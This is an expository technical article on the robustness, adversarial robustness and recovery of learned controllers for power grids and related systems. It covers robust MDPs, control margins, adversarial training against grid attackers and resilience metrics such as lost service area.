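Suppose a controller can relieve an overloaded line by switching or by redispatch, and that relief scores 100 points and failure 0. Switching has no penalty and an estimated 0.98 probability of working, but that estimate is based on little data, and anything from 0.90 to 0.99 is plausible. Redispatch has a 5-point penalty and an estimated 0.99 probability of working, with a plausible range of 0.985 to 0.995. An ordinary optimal policy uses the estimated probabilities and chooses switching, which has an expected score of 98, compared with 94 for redispatch. A robust policy uses the lowest plausible probabilities and chooses redispatch, which then has an expected score of 93.5, compared with 90 for switching.

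This equation is valid if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the worst probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. Iyengar proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming then carry over. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) gave an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one, so robustness requires practically no extra computation. That result applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. A large grid has too many configurations to list, and its flows vary continuously, so learned policies have to approximate.

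Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

A robust policy may also need a memory. Suppose only one of two buttons brings a reward, and the designer does not know which. In an example of this kind from Grand-Clément, the best policy without memory presses each button half the time. A policy with memory presses one, observes the result, and then stays with the button that works. With a discount factor of 0.9, its worst-case return is 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the policy without memory. A controller that can identify the disturbance from its effects may therefore be more robust than one that relies on a single compromise action.

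The worst-case approach can also give a probabilistic guarantee. If designers use data to build a set of models that contains the true model with 95 percent probability, the policy achieves at least its calculated worst-case return with at least 95 percent probability. This assumes that the true model stayed constant while the data were collected and is the same in operation, so the guarantee does not cover a grid that has changed since then.

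### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

Control engineers had found decades earlier that an optimal controller may not be robust. A feedback controller measures, acts and measures again. If its actions have a stronger effect than its model predicts, it overcorrects, and if the overcorrections grow, the system becomes unstable. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the effect can be before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin, measured in degrees, is how far the timing can shift before it does.

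A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal for a linear system with random Gaussian noise and a cost that grows with the square of the deviations. It estimates the system's state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate. If the controller could observe the full state, it would have provably good stability margins. In 1978 John Doyle showed that no margins are guaranteed when it has to rely on an estimate. His entire abstract was "There are none," as quoted in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026).

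Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked through a version of Doyle's example. The optimal controller becomes unstable if its actions are 0.07 percent stronger than the model predicts, or about 2 percent weaker. Its phase margin is 0.07 degrees. They then used reinforcement learning to search for a policy from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy had a cost only 8.3 percent above the optimum, but it became unstable if its actions were 1.1 percent stronger or 3.7 percent weaker. It was fragile because the reward did not account for errors in the model. Poor training was not the cause, since the search used exact expected rewards instead of noisy estimates from simulation.

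Randomised training has to include the right kind of disturbance. In this example, adding more random noise to the process during training made the margins smaller. Such noise pushes the system from outside, whereas a model error changes the effect of the controller's own actions. Multiplying those actions by a random factor during training increased the margins. The factors were drawn from ranges of up to 40 percent either side of 1, and wider ranges gave larger margins but worse performance in normal conditions. The same happened in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

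The study of gravitational-wave detectors similarly found that every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. The study remedied this by adding a bound on worst-case behaviour to the optimisation.

Doyle's example is a small, unstable system, although Venkataraman and Seiler note that stable systems can have tiny margins too. Margins are more relevant to continuous adjustments, such as those of voltage, cooling or a chemical process, than to a policy that opens and closes switches every five minutes. Some optimal controllers are robust, but Doyle's result shows that optimality doesn't guarantee robustness, so engineers have to test for it or design it in.

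### What robustness costs

Making a controller more robust often lowers its nominal performance. In the overload example, the robust policy always redispatches, which loses 4 points each time if the best estimates are right. Bennis adds that robust designs often need more resources, such as redundant equipment. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides analytical and numerical evidence that general measures of robustness and performance cannot both be maximized in networks with linear dynamics.

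A controller can sometimes become more robust without becoming less accurate under familiar conditions. De Jong and colleagues' richer graph network, for example, was more accurate than their plain one on both familiar grids and unfamiliar outages. A policy that is far from the best possible can improve in both respects, and the trade-off becomes unavoidable only near that limit.

Designers can also make the disturbance set too wide. A heatwave lowers the limits of all lines in a region together, but a rectangular set that includes it also includes unrealistic conditions in which the heat affects only the states where the policy most needs spare capacity. A policy designed for these conditions may order costly redispatch or curtailment that no real event would require. Researchers have therefore proposed narrower sets, but these don't necessarily make the policy less cautious. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible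 Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that one type, the r-rectangular set, can be replaced by a larger rectangular set without changing the solution.

The most serious cost may be fragility outside the set. Carlson and Doyle's *Complexity and robustness* (2002) describes complex systems in biology and engineering as "robust yet fragile", and argues that this behaviour is inevitably tied to their highly structured internal design. Alderson and Doyle attribute this fragility mainly to automated control, because a system that keeps things stable in normal operation can do extreme damage if it fails. One of their examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its backup computer protected against a hardware fault in the main one, but both ran the same software and crashed from the same error. A power grid controlled by two copies of one learned policy would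 have the same weakness.

Yu and colleagues say that in any feedback system, features that protect against some disturbances necessarily create hidden fragilities to others. This is a sensible general warning, but an operator can find out which fragility a particular learned policy has, and whether it is large enough to matter, only by testing the policy outside its training set.

### Events absent from training

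Recent studies have tested infrastructure controllers on faults outside their training set. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) compares two policies for local distribution networks after outages. Both policies are graph neural networks, but one also receives a summary of the power network's overall shape. They were trained on the same set of outage scenarios, then tested on three samples of 100 scenarios from outside that set. The tests measured reward, energy supplied, and how far voltages strayed beyond 5 percent above or below normal. The paper treats energy supplied as a measure of resilience, though it can also reflect how much service the network kept during the outage, which is robustness.

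During training, the policy with the extra information settled at a reward about 0.04 higher, on a scale relative to a base value. This shows that it learned better on familiar outages. Only the new scenarios can provide evidence of robustness, and they test only the kinds of outage that the researchers thought to generate.

Random scenarios become less adequate as more components fail at once. An N−k test covers the loss of any $k$ components together. A grid with 200 lines has 200 single outages, 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. To test a policy, an engineer has to simulate its sequence of actions after each combination of outages, which takes much longer than a single flow calculation. Bennis observes that preparing for every combination becomes impractical as the number of failures grows.

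*Robust defense against extreme grid events using dual-policy reinforcement learning agents* (2025) therefore searches for dangerous combinations of failures, rather than testing them all, by repeatedly setting an opponent against an agent that controls the grid. The agent, a graph network trained in Grid2Op with proximal policy optimisation, reconfigures the grid to keep it running for as long as possible. The opponent is mainly meant to represent cyberattacks, but the combinations it finds could also occur by accident. It may find a damaging combination of three failures much sooner than random sampling would. But it could also miss one, because the search covers only some of the possible combinations and depends on how good the opponent is.

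## Adversarial robustness and what an attacker changes

A power line can go out of service because of a storm or because someone deliberately opened its breakers, and the flows on the rest of the grid are the same either way. Adversarial robustness concerns only the deliberate disturbances. Nolte and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act puts unintended causes under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. The distinction also matters in practice because an attacker can choose where and when a disturbance occurs and change tactics after seeing how the controller responds.

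### What a threat model specifies

A claim of adversarial robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can alter and by how much, what they know, and what they want to achieve. A controller may cope with an attacker who falsifies a few voltage readings by 2 percent but fail against one who can open breakers.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies a learned defence for the sensors that measure voltages and currents across a grid. The attacker wants to disrupt the automatic control of the grid's frequency, can read and falsify measurements in transit, and knows the control centre's rules for detecting bad data. But the attacker can change the false values only gradually, and cannot tamper with the sensors or with the secure channel that carries a secret key. The defence keeps reassigning the sensors' identity labels so that the attacker no longer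 knows which measurement comes from which sensor.

The damage an attacker can do also depends on what it knows about the policy. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights, and a black-box attacker does not. Few real attackers would have the weights, but white-box tests are still useful because they indicate the most damage a less informed attacker could do.

Which attack is strongest depends on the opponent's goal. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a policy to regulate voltages on a 123-node distribution network, then let a white-box opponent falsify its voltage readings by up to 10% of the normal voltage. Over 50 simulated days, one attack lowered the average reward from −7.1 to −23.3 and raised the number of voltage violations from 650 to 3,000. A more refined attack with the same limit lowered the reward only to −20.0 but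 caused 5,437 violations, so an engineer who compared the two by reward alone would have missed the one that caused more violations.

### How an opponent differs from bad luck

Let $\nu$ be the opponent's strategy and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of strategies that the threat model allows. The designer then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{A}}\ J(\pi,\nu).$$

Planning for an attacker has the same form as planning for the worst plausible accident, and the same software can often do both. For example, *Robust defense against extreme grid events using dual-policy reinforcement learning agents* used an opponent in its case study to represent a natural disaster, even though the opponent targeted heavily loaded lines.

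Adversarial robustness differs from robustness to ordinary disturbances in how an operator can calculate risk. Policy P in the earlier comparison did badly only when a line outage coincided with a failed meter, which made up 1 percent of disturbances. An attacker who knows this weakness can cause that combination every time, and P's average then falls to 20. Past records are little help in estimating the risk of an attack, because ten years without one may only mean that nobody had a reason to try.

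Timing makes a large difference too. Suppose losing a certain line causes a blackout only when the grid is under stress, which happens 1 percent of the time, or about 20 five-minute steps a week. An outage at a random time then has a 1 percent chance of causing a blackout. An opponent who can observe the flows will wait for one of those 20 steps.

Many grid benchmarks use the word "opponent" for something much less capable than a real attacker. The opponent in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) disconnects random lines from a preset list and pauses between outages. The 2026 AI4RealNet challenge is a little more demanding, since its opponent picks the most heavily loaded line in a region four times as often as the least loaded one. But that opponent still attacks on a random schedule, with an average of 30 hours between outages,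 and cancels an attack if any line on the region's target list is already out of service.

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) exploited the cancellation rule in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. Their controller, which uses optimisation and simulation instead of a learned policy, disconnected one target line in each region when the grid had capacity to spare, to prevent attacks there. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios. They acknowledge that this tactic depends on the benchmark's rule, and call for opponents that adapt their timing and targets. A missing line would give a real attacker no reason to hold back, and might make the grid easier to bring down.

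In *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, Zhu and Başar (2024) borrow Norbert Wiener's contrast between two devils. The Augustinian devil is nature, which is governed by chance but keeps to its rules. The Manichean devil is an opponent who schemes and deceives to win. Zhu and Başar model protection against the Augustinian devil as a zero-sum game within known bounds, in which nature gains whatever the controller loses. They propose a nonzero-sum game for the Manichean devil, because a hidden opponent has aims of its own. They treat this second problem as one of resilience, whereas machine-learning researchers usually call a policy's ability to withstand an attack adversarial robustness.

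A deceptive opponent who stays within known limits can do no more damage than the worst case within them, so the zero-sum calculation covers that opponent too. Wiener's contrast between the two devils matters more when nobody knows the limits, or when the opponent wants something other than maximum damage. For example, someone hoping to profit from electricity prices might prefer weeks of slight congestion to a blackout.

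### When the observations are false

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal description of an attack on what a policy observes, called a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the policy a false state $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The policy acts on the false state, but the grid continues from the true one. If a line is loaded to 104 percent of its limit and the attacker can shift readings by 5 percentage points, the policy may receive a reading of 99 percent and do nothing while the line overheats.

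For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state under the worst possible opponent satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

This equation takes the minimum over the false observations $\hat s$, with the transition probabilities fixed, whereas the robust Bellman equation for accidents took it over the transition probabilities. A program can solve this equation by repeated substitution, so evaluating one policy is straightforward in a small problem.

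Finding the best policy is harder, because there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. Protecting one state can mean giving up value in another. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a three-state example. The policy that is optimal without an opponent earns no reward under attack, because the opponent can make it choose the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, because it ignores its observations and the opponent cannot mislead it.

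They also prove a limit on the damage:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and $D_{TV}$ measures how much the false observation changes the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. A policy that acts almost the same under every permitted falsification therefore loses little reward.

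The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but no policy can lose more than 200 times $R_{\max}$ in total, so the bound is informative only if $D_{TV}$ stays below about 1 percent. A policy that chooses one switching action with certainty in each state exceeds that limit as soon as a false reading changes its choice in any state. The theorem is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues used it to justify penalizing policies whose actions change too much when the observations change slightly.

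### Random noise is a weak test

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on three simulated walking robots. The random noise and the attacks had the same size limit, and the table gives average rewards.

| Robot | Training | Undisturbed | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | with penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker | ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
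| Walker | with penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | with penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

The ordinary policies kept at least 92 percent of their reward under random noise but less than a quarter under the strongest attack, so they would have seemed robust if tested only with noise.

Random errors do less harm than chosen ones because they mostly cancel. The humanoid policy has 376 inputs. If an action depended equally on all of them, and each had an error of size $\epsilon$ in a random direction, the typical total error would be $\sqrt{376}\,\epsilon$, or about 19$\epsilon$. If an attacker made every error push the same way, the total would be 376$\epsilon$, about 19 times as large. Real policies are not this simple, but the gap tends to grow with the number of inputs, and a control room has thousands of measurements.

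Tjhay and colleagues found that a learned perturbation agent on a power grid reduced all three of their robustness measures to below 30 percent of the undisturbed level.

Simply adding attacks to training did not work for the robots. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the humanoid in half of its training steps, its reward fell to 234 even when it was tested without an attack. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), alternates between training the policy and training an attacker, so that the attacker adapts as the policy improves.

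### Attacks on competition-winning grid agents

The best-known experiment on grid agents, now mainly of historical interest, is in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Pan and colleagues attacked the winners of two grid competitions held in 2020, one from the Korean university KAIST and the other from Baidu. The attacker was a learned policy whose reward was the negative of the grid agent's. It disconnected lines rather than altering the agent's observations. It could attack once every 50 steps, or roughly every four hours, and choose from about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

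The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days). Each column is a different grid, so the columns are not comparable.

| Opponent | KAIST agent, 14 nodes | KAIST agent, 36 substations | Baidu agent, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random outages | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Learned attacker | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Random outages alone could cause much of this damage. On the larger grid, they cut the KAIST agent's survival from two and a half days to under five hours, and the learned attacker shortened it by less than two hours more. The attacker's choices mattered much more for the Baidu agent, which lasted almost nine hours under random outages but only 35 minutes under attack. Real lines do not fail every four hours, so these figures measure weakness under stress and do not predict how often blackouts would occur.

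Keeping a policy secret gives limited protection. An attacker trained only against the KAIST agent cut the Nanyang competitor's survival time from 451 steps to 98. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence from other tasks that separately trained policies share weaknesses.

Performance without an attack was also a poor predictor of performance under attack. On a scale where doing nothing on an undisturbed grid scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the KAIST agent scored 47.9 without an attack and the Nanyang agent scored 2.7. Against an attacker that had trained on a third agent, they scored −23.1 and −6.8. The reversal depends on the measure, however, because the KAIST agent still survived slightly longer (444 steps compared with 409).

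Pan and colleagues then trained the KAIST agent for 100 more rounds on the larger grid, against different opponents. These are the average numbers of steps it survived afterwards.

| Opponent in the extra training | Test without outages | Test with random outages | Test with learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random outages | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 333 |

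Training with random outages did not protect the agent against the attacker. Training against the attacker improved every result, including survival under random outages, and eliminated blackouts on the undisturbed grid. Extra training alone cannot explain these improvements, since the agent trained with random outages hardly improved on the undisturbed grid.

Even so, the improved agent lasted little more than a day under attack. Pan and colleagues also kept the attacker fixed during training and left alternating training for later work, so their results do not show how the new agent would perform against an attacker that had adapted to it. It would probably do worse against such an attacker.

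### Grid defences since 2025

Later results are better, though mostly for narrower tasks. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* confirmed in 2025 that switching agents still struggled against the opponents in current benchmarks. In voltage control, however, Chung and Zhang reduced the violations under attack to zero by training against the more refined of their two attacks, which also protected against the simpler one. Training against the simpler attack left 257 violations under the refined one. Designers can therefore easily overrate a defence if they test it only against the attack they used in training.

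*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the worst-case approach to several simultaneous outages. The method searches for the most damaging combination of outages in each of many grid states, then trains a policy to respond to them. The policy responds in 0.21 milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time to act, but response time doesn't measure how well it handles combinations that the search missed.

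Haider and colleagues went further in testing adaptation. Their defence detected more than 93 percent of unfamiliar attacks from a fixed collection, and fewer than 3 percent went unnoticed. They then trained an attacker that had access to the defender's latest configuration and adapted to it. This attacker exposed weaknesses specific to particular grids, which a fixed collection cannot reveal, but detection stayed above 92 percent. This is good evidence that the defence does not depend on a predictable attacker, at least within its threat model.

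The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* describes Adversarial Resilience Learning, a German project that uses one opponent to prepare a grid operator agent for both attacks and accidents. Eric Veith's group trains the agent against this "evil twin", which can imitate a cyberattack, extreme weather or a surge in demand. In one case, the group gave the twin the charging pattern of a street in Vienna where many residents charge their electric cars after work. The twin learned to use this pattern against the grid, and the operator agent had to find a counter-strategy. The group also converts the agent's strategy into a decision tree so that engineers can check whether its rules make sense. The work began in 2018, but Veith considers field tests hardly feasible yet.

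### Whether training against attacks helps with natural changes

The Pan experiment suggests that adversarial training helps with accidental disturbances, but Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found cases where it makes policies more vulnerable to them. Korkmaz compared ordinary policies for Atari video games with policies from two kinds of adversarial training, including the penalty developed by Zhang and colleagues. Korkmaz changed the game images in ways that no attacker had optimised, such as brightening or slightly rotating them. Brightness shifts of 3.1 to 20, on a scale of 0 to 255, made adversarially trained policies fail almost completely but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one.

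Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks mainly alter the fine detail of an image, while a change in brightness affects the whole image evenly. Training against one can make a policy more sensitive to the other. A policy controlling a power grid might have a similar problem if it learned to ignore small inconsistencies between meters but failed when a heatwave raised demand everywhere.

The evidence is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. In a comparison on two games with changes of fixed size, most changes were severe enough to ruin every policy, so they provide little evidence about which training is better. Blurring favoured adversarial training in one game, where the ordinary policy lost 98 percent of its score and the policy with the penalty lost less than 1 percent. After adversarial training, robots and voltage controllers have also performed better when not under attack.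 For instance, the undisturbed reward of Chung and Zhang's policy rose from −7.1 to −6.7.

These results would be consistent if training against an attack helps more with natural changes that resemble it. Pan's attacker disconnected lines, as storms do, so practice against the attacker was also useful for storms. A change in brightness is very different from the small alterations to individual pixels in Korkmaz's test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about image recognition, and proposes training on a model of natural variation instead of small worst-case errors. For a grid, that would mean simulating heatwaves, ageing equipment and new patterns of demand as well as attacks.

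### What a worst-case guarantee covers

A good enough worst-case guarantee makes it unnecessary to distinguish natural disturbances from adversarial ones. If a policy scores at least 75 against every disturbance in a set, it does so whether the disturbance comes from the weather or an opponent. This is a strong reason to prefer proofs to tests where engineers can get them.

Surviving one attack does not prove that a controller is safe from every permitted attack. One of the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained to play the game Pong kept a perfect score of 21 under the attack they tried, while an ordinary policy dropped to the minimum of −21. Yet their method could not certify any of the trained policy's actions as safe from every permitted falsification of its input, so a different attack might have succeeded.

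Even a proof of robustness covers only the chosen set of perturbations. In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255, and the shifts that defeated Korkmaz's policies were at least three times as large. A valid guarantee for the smaller changes could therefore have given no protection against these shifts. An attacker who knows a design limit has a strong incentive to exceed it, whereas bad weather does so only occasionally.

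A defence can make a system more vulnerable if one of its assumptions fails. Haider and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot obtain the secret key, but they also tested what happens if it leaks. When the defence relabelled only a small share of the sensors, more attacks went undetected than with no defence, because the control centre put the false data back where the attacker wanted it when it tried to restore the labels. They therefore have the control centre identify some of the sensors by predicting their measurements, which does not require the key.

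## Recovery after performance has dropped

No disturbance set includes everything that can happen, so even a robust controller will sometimes lose performance. Recovery is the return of performance after such a drop. Engineers measure it by plotting the service level against time. The service level is the quantity the public depends on, such as the share of electricity demand that the grid supplies.

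### The service curve and its measures

Suppose a storm reaches a town at noon. The share of demand supplied falls steadily from 100 percent to 60 percent by one o'clock, then stays there for two hours while crews locate the damage. It then climbs steadily back to 100 percent by seven. On a graph, the curve slopes down, runs flat, and slopes up again more gently.

The depth of this drop is 40 percentage points. The time to the low point is 1 hour, and the time to restoration, counted from the start of the drop, is 7 hours. The lost area is the area between the curve and the normal level. If $Q(t)$ is the service level in percent, and the drop lasts from $t_0$ to $t_r$, then

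$$L=\int_{t_0}^{t_r}\big(100-Q(t)\big)\,dt = 20+80+80 = 180 \text{ percentage-point hours.}$$

The three numbers are the losses while performance falls, while it stays at its lowest level, and while it recovers. Together they equal the loss from a complete blackout lasting 1.8 hours. If the curve tracks the number of customers with power instead of the demand met, the lost area is the total time that customers spend without power, as *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) points out.

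Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced the lost area in 2003 to measure how communities recover from earthquakes. An earthquake does most of its damage at once, so the curve drops vertically and then rises, forming a "resilience triangle". A triangle with the storm's depth and restoration time has an area of only 140, mainly because it leaves out the two hours at the low point. Power engineers therefore often use a trapezoid with a flat bottom. *Dynamic Resilience Assessment of Power Systems With Data Center Load Events* (2026) applies the same phases (disturbance, degraded state and restoration) to large data centres that suddenly disconnect from the grid. It scores each phase separately, then combines the scores in a weighted sum.

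Most measures of resilience for whole energy systems are distances or areas on this curve, according to *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026). But one number is rarely enough. A drop of 10 points that lasts 18 hours also has a lost area of 180. A clinic with eight hours of battery power would get through the storm but might not get through the longer, shallower event. Engineers also have to decide when recovery is complete, because the curve may never return exactly to its starting point. The same review describes heating systems whose service rebounds before it settles at a new normal level. A common solution is to count recovery as complete at a threshold such as 95 percent, which the town reaches at half past six.

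### What real outages look like

Real events do not fit the trapezoid neatly. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) found that outages and repairs routinely overlap, because crews restore some lines while the storm is still disconnecting others. *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (2025) shows repairs lagging behind outages in an Indianapolis windstorm. The paper describes the lost area as hard to calculate accurately and proposes the number of outages and the total restoration time as practical substitutes.

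The area has a simple formula when the curve counts components out of service. Dobson (2023), in *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events*, shows that

$$L = n\,\bar\rho,$$

where $n$ is the number of outages and $\bar\rho$ is the mean time to repair one. Preventing 10 percent of outages therefore reduces the area exactly as much as making repairs 10 percent faster.

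Dobson applied this approach to North American transmission events from 2015 to 2021 that had at least ten outages. In a typical event, 14 outages occur within 2.7 hours, and the first line returns after about half an hour. Based on Dobson's parameters, about ten lines are out at the worst moment, and the lost area is about 232 line-hours. Half of the repairs are complete 5 hours after the first repair, but reaching 95 percent takes another 62 hours.

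*Methods for Analysis and Quantification of Power System Resilience* (Stanković, Tomsovic and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the service that customers receive from the condition of the infrastructure, because a line can be out of service without anyone losing electricity. With enough spare capacity, the infrastructure can deteriorate badly before customers notice. During recovery, every customer may have power again while the grid still fails the N-1 criterion. An operator who measured recovery only until power returned would miss this period, when one more fault could cause another outage.

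### Failing rarely or recovering quickly

Zhu and Başar use a model with two states, working and failed. At each time step, a working system fails with probability $p$, and a failed one recovers with probability $q$. They associate a low $p$ with robustness and a high $q$ with resilience. They use "resilience" mainly to mean recovery, although many engineers also count robustness as part of it.

The model makes it possible to calculate availability, the long-run share of time that the system works. If $a_t$ is the probability that it works at step $t$, then

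$$a_{t+1}=a_t(1-p)+(1-a_t)q .$$

In the long run this probability settles at a constant $a$, at which failures and recoveries balance:

$$ap=(1-a)q \quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

Two hypothetical policies run in one-hour steps. Policy A rarely fails but recovers slowly, while policy B fails four times as often per working hour but recovers much faster.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
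| Probability of failing, per working hour | 1/2000 | 1/500 |
| Probability of recovering, per failed hour | 1/100 | 1/5 |
| Availability | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| Failures per year | about 4 | about 17 |
| Average length of a failure | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| Lost hours per year | 417 | 87 |

B is clearly better if the only cost of a failure is the time without service. But some costs do not depend on how long a failure lasts. A chemical plant may have to discard a batch and clean its equipment even if control returns within minutes. If each failure has a fixed cost equal to $c$ lost hours, the yearly totals are

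$$417+4.17c \ \text{ for A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 87+17.35c \ \text{ for B.}$$

These are equal at $c \approx 25$, so A is the better choice once the fixed penalty for a failure exceeds about 25 lost hours.

Other losses more than double when a failure lasts twice as long, which favours B. A hospital's generator can easily cover a few hours but may run out of fuel after three days. Nearly half of A's failures last longer than three days, whereas fewer than one in 200 of B's last longer than one day. However, B works for only about three weeks between failures on average, compared with about twelve for A. Bennis describes a similar trade-off in wireless networks between recovering quickly and working for a long time before the next failure.

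Availability depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$, so either halving A's probability of failing or doubling its probability of recovering would raise its availability to 97.6 percent. But only halving the probability of failing would also reduce the number of failures, from about four a year to about two. If each failure has any fixed cost, this improvement in robustness is worth more.

This also limits the conclusion Zhu and Başar draw from their model that robustness becomes secondary if recovery is certain ($q=1$). Policy B would then lose only about 17 hours a year, but it would still fail about 17 times. If each failure carries a fixed penalty equal to 25 lost hours, those failures would add the equivalent of 437 lost hours.

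Designers may also have to divide one budget between preventing failures and recovering from them. Zhu and Başar describe a study of an infrastructure network in which the best division depended on how severe the expected disaster was. Spending most of the money on strong links in advance was best for a mild disaster, but for a catastrophic one it was better to build a minimal network first and keep the rest of the money for repairs, presumably because the disaster would destroy most of what the designer had built.

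The model's main simplification is its constant probability of recovery. Real repairs include more quick ones and more very slow ones than this rule predicts. In Dobson's typical event, half of the repairs are complete within 5 hours of the first one, and 95 percent within 67 hours. With a constant probability and the same average repair time, those figures would be 12 and 52 hours.

Failures also differ in size. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports that the number of outages in large events approximately follows a power law, so very large events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. A few of them can dominate the average, and a short record may contain none. Engineers can instead average the cost of only the worst events, but according to the 2026 study of customer outages, a reliable estimate may require more events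 than a utility has on record. The two-state model is best for comparing how controllers handle routine faults and is poorly suited to planning for hurricanes.

### How a frozen policy can recover

A frozen policy still responds to what it observes, so it can recover if training taught it good actions for abnormal states. For example, a cooling controller whose training included overheated rooms may have learned to run every chiller at full power when a room overheats. A controller trained only near the target temperature would have had no examples to learn this from.

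Common training methods can leave a controller without practice in recovery. Grid2Op episodes end when demand goes unmet, so a policy trained there gets no practice in restoring supply. Imitation learning has a similar problem if the data exclude the expert's failures, as they did in de Jong and colleagues' 2025 study. The obvious remedy is to start some training episodes after the damage has occurred. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) starts every episode with all critical loads disconnected, so the policy has to learn to restore them.

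A frozen policy can also recover by adjusting another controller. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained policies to retune a conventional feedback controller at every step, within fixed bounds. They simulated a simple process and attacked its measurements by adding noise or a growing bias, or by freezing the signal at its last value. Policies rewarded for reducing both the current and the accumulated error recovered best. Policies rewarded for reducing only the current error learned faster but recovered less well. No single controller was the most resilient, the most accurate and the least computationally demanding.

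One of their measures, which they call adaptive capacity, shows how easily a recovery score can mislead. It compares the mean squared error before an attack with the error after recovery:

$$\text{AdC}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{after}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{before}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. Garcés and colleagues interpret values between 0 and 1 as partial recovery. But a controller that returns exactly to its earlier error scores 0, and one that remains slightly worse also scores 0. A positive score requires the error to be *lower* than before the attack. The formula therefore measures improvement, and it cannot distinguish full recovery from none.

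Performance may also return for reasons unrelated to the policy. If the wind drops, an overloaded line may return to its normal range by itself. Bennis notes that systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so even a good policy may recover slowly when the grid is close to one, such as voltage collapse. Engineers can separate these effects by restarting the simulator from the same disturbed state, once with the policy, once with no action and once with the fallback. A robustness score cannot replace this test, and Li and colleagues use a separate formula for recovery in their experiments.

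### Recovery by people and backup systems

After a large blackout, people carry out most of the recovery. Stanković and colleagues explain that operators start with black-start generators, which can start without power from the grid. The operators then look for a safe sequence of switching actions to reconnect lines, power stations and customers. Each action can disturb the small, fragile grid restored so far. Operators rarely make these decisions in daily work, so Stanković and colleagues consider staff training probably the most important preparation. A learned policy that took over routine switching could leave operators with even less practice.

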